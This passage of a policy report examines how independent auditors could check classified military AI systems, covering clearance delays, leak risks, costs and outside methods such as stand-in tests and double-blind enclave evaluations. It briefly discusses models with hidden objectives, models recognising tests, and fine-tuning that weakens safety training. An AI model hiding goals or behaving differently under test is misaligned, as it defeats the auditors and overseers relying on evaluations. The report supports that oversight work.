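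Suppliers and allies have more leverage than independent auditors would, because the government cannot easily do without them. But their checks do not amount to an audit. A company that sells the targeting software has a financial reason not to look too hard for faults, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may have discouraged other companies from setting conditions. An ally that discovers a fault might raise it privately and never tell the American public. Independent auditors could measure the software's error rate and would have fewer reasons to hide it.

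Deeks's diagnosis does not show that a new sponsor is necessary, though. The existing overseers lack technical skill more than clearances, and they could bring that skill in from outside. GAO could take on the nonprofit's testers as temporary staff or contractors, who would work under GAO's right to see records. The Pentagon's inspector general could do the same, although the Secretary of Defense could stop that audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors of AI companies fill gaps in their expertise by bringing in subcontractors or forming a consortium.

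Congress could find out how well this would work by asking GAO to hire a few machine-learning specialists and test one classified system already in use. If the service handed over its mission logs within a few weeks, there would be much less need for a new board. If GAO got the logs only after a year and a threatened lawsuit, Congress could write legislation to address that specific refusal.

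## What are the security risks, delays and costs?

If an auditor leaks a secret, the agency that owns the secret has to deal with the damage, no matter who sponsored the auditor. Security officials therefore have serious arguments for limiting outside audits, and some of them apply more to AI than to other equipment.

### The security case against outside auditors

Each additional person who learns a secret adds some risk, because they might sell it, post it online or mention it to a friend. Wrongly admitting an auditor is also harder to correct than wrongly turning one away. An agency can admit a rejected auditor the next year, but it cannot take back an AI system's error rates once a foreign military has read them.

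Auditors would ask for some of the material that would do the most damage if it leaked. Their report would list the faults in a drone's software in one place, while an engineer who maintains the drone's camera may know little about them. In the earlier drone example, an enemy that learned the software had trouble with fog would move its missile launchers in fog. If it also obtained the model's weights, it could test camouflage on its own copy until it found a pattern that worked. Even if the service knew about the leak, it might need months to retrain the model.

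A group that audits many systems is a further security risk because agencies split secrets between programmes so that one traitor cannot reveal them all. Auditors who tested a targeting system one year and satellite software the next would learn the weak points of both, though the two systems' engineers never meet. A foreign intelligence service that could recruit only one person might well choose one of these auditors.

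Universities employ many foreign researchers, run open networks and routinely share results. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of export violations. He had let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. The data was export-controlled but not classified. Still, the case shows how academics can break security rules by working as they normally do.

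The agency also knows things that a sponsor may not, such as whether an enemy already suspects a weakness, or which spy would be in danger if a particular date became public. A body that exists to arrange audits also has a reason to underestimate their risks.

### Who has leaked

The government already trusts many people with secrets. At a meeting in September 2026, DCSA said that about 984,000 contractor staff, roughly a quarter of the total, were enrolled in continuous vetting (automated checks on people it has already investigated), according to the job site ClearanceJobs. That implies a total of almost four million people, though some may be in positions of public trust that involve no secrets. In October 2019, about 4.2 million people were eligible for classified information, according to an official count. DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according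 to Overbaugh (2026), in *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*, written when he was also DCSA's acting director. A team of 15 auditors would have added about one investigation for every 9,500 carried out that year.

An agency could fairly reply that this is the wrong comparison, because most of those four million people know nothing about the drone software. If 60 people know its error rates, adding 15 auditors would increase that number by a quarter.

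The best-known leakers and spies of recent decades had ordinary government or contractor jobs. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst, Edward Snowden worked for an NSA contractor, Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA, and Jack Teixeira did computer support for the Air National Guard. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and Russia, were career officers of the CIA and FBI. All six had passed the government's security checks, and none was an outside auditor.

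The absence of outside reviewers from the six famous leak cases is weak evidence that they are safe, because there have been so few of them. Suppose one cleared person in 10,000 is an outside reviewer, and reviewers leak 100 times as often as other cleared people. Reviewers would account for only about 1% of leaks, so a list of six cases would probably include none of them.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers shows a risk of giving outsiders access to classified material. Ellsberg worked at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advised the Pentagon, and had authorised access to the papers, a critical history of the Vietnam War that he had helped to write. He copied them and gave them to *The New York Times*, which began publishing them in 1971. An auditor might be tempted to do the same after finding that a weapon was killing the wrong people, if the agency forbade the auditor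 to say so.

Overseers have leaked too. In 1976 the House of Representatives voted to keep its intelligence committee's report on the CIA secret, but someone gave it to the CBS reporter Daniel Schorr, and *The Village Voice* printed much of it. Investigators never found the source.

There is no well-known leak by the Kennedy records board, the State Department's historical committee or JASON. But these groups are small, and some leaks go undetected. JASON has had at most about 60 members for most of its 65 years, or roughly 3,900 person-years. Even if no member ever leaked anything, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only leak rates above about 1 in 1,300 per member per year. If four in four million clearance holders cause a serious leak in a typical year, the ordinary rate is one in a million. JASON's record therefore can't show whether academics are as safe as other clearance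 holders or hundreds of times more likely to leak.

For a team of 15, these two rates would mean a yearly chance of a leak of 0.0015% or about 1.2%. An official could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second. Leak rates by type of clearance holder would help settle the question, but agencies do not publish them, so both sides are largely guessing.

### How far the other arguments go

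The argument about foreign researchers is weaker for classified work than for university research in general. The citizenship rule already excludes most of them, and testers would use approved computers in a secure room rather than the campus network. The remaining risk is that a cleared professor talks too freely to uncleared students, as in Roth's case. Training and inspections reduce that risk but cannot remove it.

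Agencies know more than outsiders about the harm a disclosure could cause, but they can overstate it. In 1971 the government told the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers would gravely damage national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of such a threat from the publication. The papers were a history, though, and the error rates of a weapon in service would be far more useful to an enemy.

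Gathering a system's weaknesses in one report is a real risk, but it arises with the agency's own testers as well. If nobody measures how the software performs in fog, an enemy may still discover the problem by watching which of its own vehicles survive. The extra risk from outsiders is worth taking only if they find faults that insiders miss or would not report. A sponsor could reduce the risk by sending different teams to different programmes, so that no auditor learned the weak points of several systems. This would cost more and make it harder for auditors to compare systems.

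### How long a personal clearance takes

The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the newest government-wide figures. It comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee reform of the vetting system. For April to June 2026, the council projected that vetting would take 146 days from start to finish for high-risk posts, which include those that need Top Secret clearance, and 82 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those that need Secret. Its targets are 75 and 40 days. These figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases. Congress set that convention in 2004, and the council is now abandoning it because it hides the slowest cases.

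A nonprofit's staff would normally go through DCSA's process for contractors, which is slower. At the September meeting, DCSA gave averages for all contractor cases:

- An initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision.
- An initial Secret clearance took 197 days, of which 117 were for the decision.

ClearanceJobs warns against comparing these averages with older figures for the fastest 90%. Surprisingly, though, deciding a case now takes longer than investigating it. DCSA partly explained this in March, when it said that clearing its investigation backlog had sent a large number of finished cases to the officials who decide them. About 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were then waiting, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting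 Minutes* (2026). At the same meeting, the head of the office that hears contractors' appeals said 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Most auditors who find a sponsor should therefore get a clearance eventually.

The investigation backlog is far below its peak but has started to grow again. Overbaugh puts it at 725,000 cases in April 2018, just over 290,000 in September 2024 and about 100,000 in January 2026. By June it was 121,000 according to the Performance Accountability Council's main report, or more than 152,000 according to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Neither document explains the difference. According to the supplement, the backlog grew because of new requests from the military and other agencies, and because of continuous vetting alerts that need a follow-up investigation. Those follow-ups tripled in one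 quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

All of these figures deserve some caution because GAO (2025) found that more than 60% of the clearance data held by the Director of National Intelligence's office for fiscal 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

Auditors who joined an intelligence agency as temporary staff could wait longer. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* tells applicants to expect a wait of 9 to 12 months on average and says an existing clearance may not shorten it.

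### Facility clearances and secure rooms

DCSA publishes no average time for clearing organisations. Job sites and consultants quote many figures, and Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, traces the more reliable ones to DCSA documents. According to its December 2025 newsletter, DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and returns 67% because something is missing or incomplete. Its fiscal 2027 budget request reports 1,132 clearances issued in fiscal 2025 and 247 cases pending, down from 482 two years earlier.

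The 67% return rate is separate from the older rejection rates in a DCSA memo that took effect in March 2023, which were 53% for sponsorship requests and 70% for the applications that organisations send in afterwards. Most returned applicants try again, so a 67% return rate does not mean that 67% of organisations fail. The common mistakes are errors in ownership charts, errors in answers about foreign ties, and lists of managers that contradict the governing documents. A nonprofit with a London donor could easily make all three the first time it applies.

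MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) draws on evidence from 105 organisations, including 12 academic institutions and several industry councils. It found that contracting offices were often unwilling to sponsor companies or did not understand how to. Reviewing foreign influence and agreeing remedies commonly took 40 weeks or more. Approval of secure rooms was slow and unpredictable, and one agency might not accept a room that another had approved, so organisations built duplicates.

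MITRE blamed most of these problems on inconsistent practice and few on gaps in law or basic policy. Agencies could therefore fix much of this without Congress, which is encouraging for auditors. But the evidence came from industry, which pays to comply with the rules and would bear little of the damage from a leak. An industry representative told the March meeting that getting a facility approved for classified work takes 12 to 18 months. Another asked DCSA to stop making universities follow a process modelled on companies.

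### AI-assisted vetting and the pace of model releases

DCSA hopes AI will shorten the wait. A DCSA official quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, said the agency was trying to use AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. Under its strategy for fiscal 2026 to 2028, DCSA also plans to give the officials who decide cases better software and to make virtual interviews the default.

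These tools target the right stage, since the decision now takes more than half the time needed for a contractor's clearance. But the agency has a poor record with software. It originally expected to finish its main vetting system in 2019 and has repeatedly delayed it, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026). Overbaugh, who told Congress that earlier DCSA leaders had been too optimistic, promised the full system by fiscal 2028. Auditors who apply now should therefore expect current waiting times.

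If the nonprofit in the drone example spends 40 weeks resolving concerns about its London donor's influence, and its testers then wait the average 197 days for Secret clearances, 477 days, or nearly 16 months, will pass before any of them sees an image. The wait could be shorter if DCSA processes some of the testers earlier, or longer if the nonprofit has to submit its package twice.

Commercial AI changes much faster than that. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 4 in May and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. If a military service had adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the nonprofit had found a sponsor the same day, its testers would have started work in June 2026. A service that retrained its own model every three months would be on its sixth version by then.

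Military systems often stay in use long after newer models appear, so a delayed audit might still be worth doing. Most of the delay also happens only once, because a team that stays cleared could start on the next version within weeks if the agency agreed and the data was ready.

### What a 15-person team would cost

DCSA charges contractors no fee for facility or personal clearances, as Jones notes, so the government would pay for the investigations. The table shows the total cost to everyone involved if a team of 15 testers works either at Secret level in a government building or at Top Secret level in a secure room of its own.

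The estimate uses DCSA's average waiting times and assumes round numbers for prices. It assumes that a Secret investigation costs $450 and a Top Secret one $5,500, close to what DCSA has charged other agencies in recent years. It also assumes $700 a square foot for the room and $200,000 a year for each tester's pay and overheads. The testers can do unclassified work while they wait, so the estimate counts only a quarter of that time as lost.

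| Item | Secret, government building | Top Secret, own room |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 15 × $450 = $6,750 | 15 × $5,500 = $82,500 |
| Time lost while waiting | 15 × $200,000 × 197/365 × 0.25 = $405,000 | 15 × $200,000 × 243/365 × 0.25 = $499,000 |
| Secure room | None | 1,500 sq ft × $700 = $1,050,000 |
| Computers and secure network | Government supplies them | $250,000 |
| Security officer, first year | Half-time, $75,000 | Full-time, $150,000 |
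| Total | About $490,000 | About $2 million |

The investigations make up less than 5% of either total. Building prices vary a lot, and the second total would be about $1.6 million at $400 a square foot or about $2.5 million at $1,000. If the testers had nothing else to do while they waited, the second total would rise by another $1.5 million. Neither total includes the processors needed to run a very large model on a classified network, which could cost more than everything else combined.

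Two million dollars is a small sum for the Pentagon, but it is a fifth of the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI centre and far too much to spend on one audit. If the team did two audits a year for five years, the startup cost would fall to about $190,000 an audit, plus $75,000 for the security officer. An auditor with only occasional work would therefore do better to share or borrow a room.

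### Clearing a pool in advance

A standing pool of cleared auditors would remove most of the delay. Moving an existing clearance to another part of the Defense Department takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplement, compared with 197 days for a new Secret clearance. A pool of 100 people would add very little to DCSA's workload.

The main obstacle is the rule against clearing people without a foreseeable need. The government could relax this rule or satisfy it with an umbrella contract for regular audits. MITRE recommends a five-year eligibility period for people and organisations, so that more of them are ready when an agency has classified work. MITRE meant this for defence suppliers, but auditors would benefit even more because their work comes at longer intervals.

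Continuous vetting makes a pool of cleared auditors easier to maintain, since members no longer need a full reinvestigation every few years. But *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors complained in September that unresolved alerts had kept cleared employees from moving to new positions or programmes. Auditors would change programmes more often than most staff, so an unresolved alert about an old debt or a mistaken arrest could keep an auditor out of several audits. DCSA has promised better data on how it resolves alerts, but contractors still have no reliable deadline.

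A pool adds little risk of a leak between audits, when its members see nothing new. But it gives a foreign intelligence service a list of people to recruit, so the sponsor should probably keep the membership secret. That would make it harder for the public to check whether the members are independent.

### Shared rooms and government buildings

Congress has already authorised a pilot of shared secure space under the 2025 defence authorisation act. It lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems, according to the minutes of the March meeting. DCSA said it had a design for these sites in which no data is stored on the premises. Auditors would read the files over a secure connection, leaving little on site for a burglar or dishonest manager to steal. MITRE also recommends a register of approved rooms across the Defense Department, and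 more government rooms where contractors can read and write classified documents.

Shared rooms would save an auditor most of the million-dollar construction cost and perhaps a year of waiting for approval. They are better suited to reading logs and writing reports than to running large models, unless the provider also has enough processors. They also need careful scheduling, because testers for one programme should not overhear testers for another.

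Security officials would usually prefer auditors to work inside a government building. The data stays in place, guards can search people as they leave, and officials can record every file an auditor opens. These records would help catch a leaker and might deter one. They would also show the audited agency which faults the auditors were looking for, days or weeks before the auditors were ready to report them.

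The building could belong to an agency other than the one under audit. If the drone service sent its images and software to an Energy Department laboratory, the testers could work under guard without the service watching their searches. The laboratory's security staff would keep the records and show them to the service only if they suspected a leak. The service would have to trust another department with a copy of its data. Agencies already do this when they share intelligence, though usually on terms that the owner sets.

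## Can outsiders audit classified AI without clearances?

Clearing a team of testers can take more than a year, and cleared testers still see only what the agency shows them. Auditors therefore have good reason to study a classified system from outside. They could test the commercial model the system uses, write tests for cleared staff to run, or use encrypted hardware that runs their private test on the agency's private model and releases only the results.

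### Testing the commercial model

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to put their AI models on its classified networks. Some of these companies, including OpenAI and Google, sell similar models to the public, and an auditor can test those without asking the Pentagon. For example, the auditor could have a model summarise 1,000 declassified cables and count the summaries that contain invented facts. If one in ten did, analysts using a classified version of the model would want to know whether theirs had the same problem. A good score would be less informative, because the classified version can differ from the public one.

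A company may have loosened the safeguards on the government version of its model. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they work with classified information. That makes sense for an analyst who needs a summary of a captured bomb manual, but it means the commercial model's refusals are a poor guide to what the government version will refuse.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can strip out a model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. They also found that trivial changes to the set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores, so an auditor can't estimate a fine-tuned model's score by subtracting a fixed amount from the commercial model's score.

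An audit's results can also depend on the language of its test prompts. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small Google model fine-tuned on harmless Portuguese text complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese as before. Versions tuned in languages other than English generally complied with fewer such prompts in English. An auditor who tested only in English could have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

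In March 2026 the Pentagon was also discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, which models had until then been allowed only to read, according to The Decoder. Outsiders could not reproduce that training. But the Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first, and outsiders could reasonably ask for those results.

Connected tools and working conditions also matter. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites research showing that a model's safety can change when it can search a collection of documents. NIST distinguishes model testing, which confirms what an application can do, from field testing, which looks at its effects when people use it regularly. Field testing would cover, for example, how a tired analyst uses the application with 30 seconds to check a target.

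The auditor may be unable to fill these gaps by asking the developer. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to stress this, because it was disputing the claim that it could interfere in military operations.

Auditors could estimate how much some of the changes matter by fine-tuning the commercial model on public military documents. If ten such versions had similar error rates, the classified version would be more likely to have a similar one. But the company must allow fine-tuning, and it also controls access before release. According to Ticong (2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Software built specially to recognise targets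 from a drone might have no commercial version.

### Stand-in tests that cleared staff run

The nonprofit in the drone example could park lorries and a plywood missile launcher in a field and film them from a commercial drone on clear and foggy days. Its two foreign engineers could help because the footage would not be classified. Cleared staff would then run the footage through the real software and report the scores.

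If the software again did much worse in fog, the test would reveal the weakness that didn't show up in the service's own clear-weather images. It would not establish the software's accuracy in the field, because the testers still wouldn't know how often the drones fly in fog, and the plywood and cheaper camera might also cause errors. The gap between the clear-weather and fog scores is more reliable than either score, since both come from the same camera and the same plywood.

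The auditors would have to trust the staff to test the version now in service, run every image and report the first attempt. They would also depend on officials to release the scores. That is a lot of trust to place in staff who may work for the programme office. GAO or another agency's laboratory could run the test instead, using people it has already cleared.

A sealed test set, which the agency cannot see in advance, would keep the service from training its software on the test images. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does something similar with its AILuminate safety benchmark, which has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. But once the service's staff have run a sealed set, they have a copy, so the auditors need a new one each time. MLCommons warns that its prompts are artificial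 and that a good score does not mean a model is safe.

Random checks would help catch staff who run the test dishonestly or carelessly. Suppose the staff run 100 batches of images and alter the results of five. If inspectors repeat 20 randomly chosen batches, they have about a 68% chance of catching at least one altered batch, and if they repeat 40, about 93%. They should copy the software from a drone in service, because the programme office might give them the same wrong version it tested. The inspectors would need clearances but could come from GAO or an inspector general's office.

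Auditors can also send code instead of images. In 2023 outside researchers analysed viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion without seeing it, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). EleutherAI, a research group, has let outsiders examine a private training dataset in much the same way. Code run on the service's mission logs could measure accuracy with the real camera, targets and weather.

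The code would need accurate labels showing which vehicles were missile launchers, though, and the auditors could not check those labels. If busy analysts had labelled the logs by accepting the software's answers, the code would calculate nearly perfect accuracy.

### How secure computation works

In an ordinary stand-in test, the agency's staff can read the auditors' questions. Secure computation can hide the test from the agency and the model from the auditors. The version closest to practical use uses an enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running.

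OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software called PySyft for running such tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side checks that the signed fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake version of its model or test, so the other can write code that fits.
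4. The two sides upload the real model, the real test and the code for each over encrypted connections. They can black out secret parts of the code if PySyft's tools confirm that the hidden parts call only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

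The fingerprint shows which software the enclave ran. It does not show that the model the service uploaded is the one its drones carry.

### The pilots so far

In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). An old public model (GPT-2) and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the two sides' secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took just over a minute, and most of the rest was spent preparing and approving the code. The outside researcher could see the model's whole design, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this pilot did not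 protect anyone's real secrets.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to link a test result to a specific model, so later users can check that they have the version the auditors tested. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use this in court after an accident. It would be just as useful for a drone whose software a military service retrains every three months, if someone could read the fingerprint of the software on the drone.

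Their prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text). The same work cost $0.12 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Newer graphics processors with built-in enclaves should remove most of this extra cost.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of a company's real, confidential model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

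Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge the gaps. Google could not replace all its proprietary code within the project, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint, so AVERI was partly trusting the company whose model it was testing. An auditor would face the same problem if the Pentagon ran the checking service.

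The pilot used a single processor, and the largest models need many. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that also encrypts the links between processors, but Trask and colleagues still list tests across many machines as future work.

No public pilot appears to have involved a classified system. In March 2026 the Commerce Department's AI centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI when models or data must stay confidential for reasons such as national security (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026)). The agreement does not commit any agency to letting outsiders test its systems.

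A classified test would also need somewhere to run. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that their security still depends on whoever physically holds the machine not tampering with the chip, and cites recent successful attacks. If the Pentagon held the machine, its engineers could try to read the auditors' test. Running the test on an ordinary commercial cloud would put the classified model at risk. A third agency's laboratory would be easier for both sides to accept.

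### Who approves the result

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff read and graded the model's answers. An official probably wouldn't allow that for a model trained on spy-satellite images, because an answer might contain secret information. The agency would more likely release a few numbers, and even those need approval, since a number such as the model's error rate in fog can be classified regardless of how the testers obtained it.

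Officials also have to limit how many results they release. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, such as a square on a map. A dishonest auditor could therefore extract a secret through questions that each looked harmless. Reviewing the code before it runs reduces this risk, but it also lets the agency refuse questions it doesn't like.

The two sides could agree before the test on what will be released. For example, the service could promise to release a pass or fail result against thresholds of 90% in clear weather and 80% in fog. This would be better than having an official review a finished report, because an official who must approve the release before the test cannot withhold a result for being bad. But a cautious official would have to assume the worst possible score, and might refuse to release anything about fog.

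### Which questions each method can answer

The table assumes that the agency cooperates. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it.

| Question | Commercial model | Stand-in test | Secure computation | Left for a cleared person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is it? | A rough guide | Accuracy on public data | Accuracy on real data, if the agency supplies it | Check the labels and the version in use |
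| Is it robust? | Faults the fielded version may share | How much each condition lowers the score | The same, with the test kept secret | Look for conditions the testers did not think of |
| Does it have hidden objectives? | Some evidence, especially with the weights | Little, as the model may recognise a test | Results of automated checks on the weights | Investigate odd results |
| Do people use it within the rules? | Nothing | Whether it refuses forbidden requests | Counts from the logs | Compare the logs with what people did |

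Outside methods are best at testing robustness, because auditors can create fog, camouflage or misleading text without knowing any secrets.

Hidden objectives are much harder to test for. Trask and colleagues note that some tests, including those that measure a model's internal activity while it works, require direct access to the weights. An enclave could run such a test if both sides approved the code. But researchers usually need to investigate odd results with further tests, and both sides would have to approve each one. A clean result on the commercial model would not rule out an objective that the model acquired in later training.

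Compliance depends mostly on people. Suppose the rules require an analyst to review every target before a strike. Code in an enclave could count the strikes with no logged review, but it could not detect whether the analyst had looked at the image or just clicked "approve" 200 times in an hour. A cleared person would have to check this by watching the analysts at work, interviewing them and comparing the logs with other records.

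Combining these methods would reduce the number of outsiders who need clearances. In the drone example, 13 of the nonprofit's 15 staff could film the lorries, write the tests and analyse the scores that officials released. The other two would need clearances to check the labels, copy the software from a drone and talk to the analysts. They would still need a sponsor, and the service could refuse to show them a drone.
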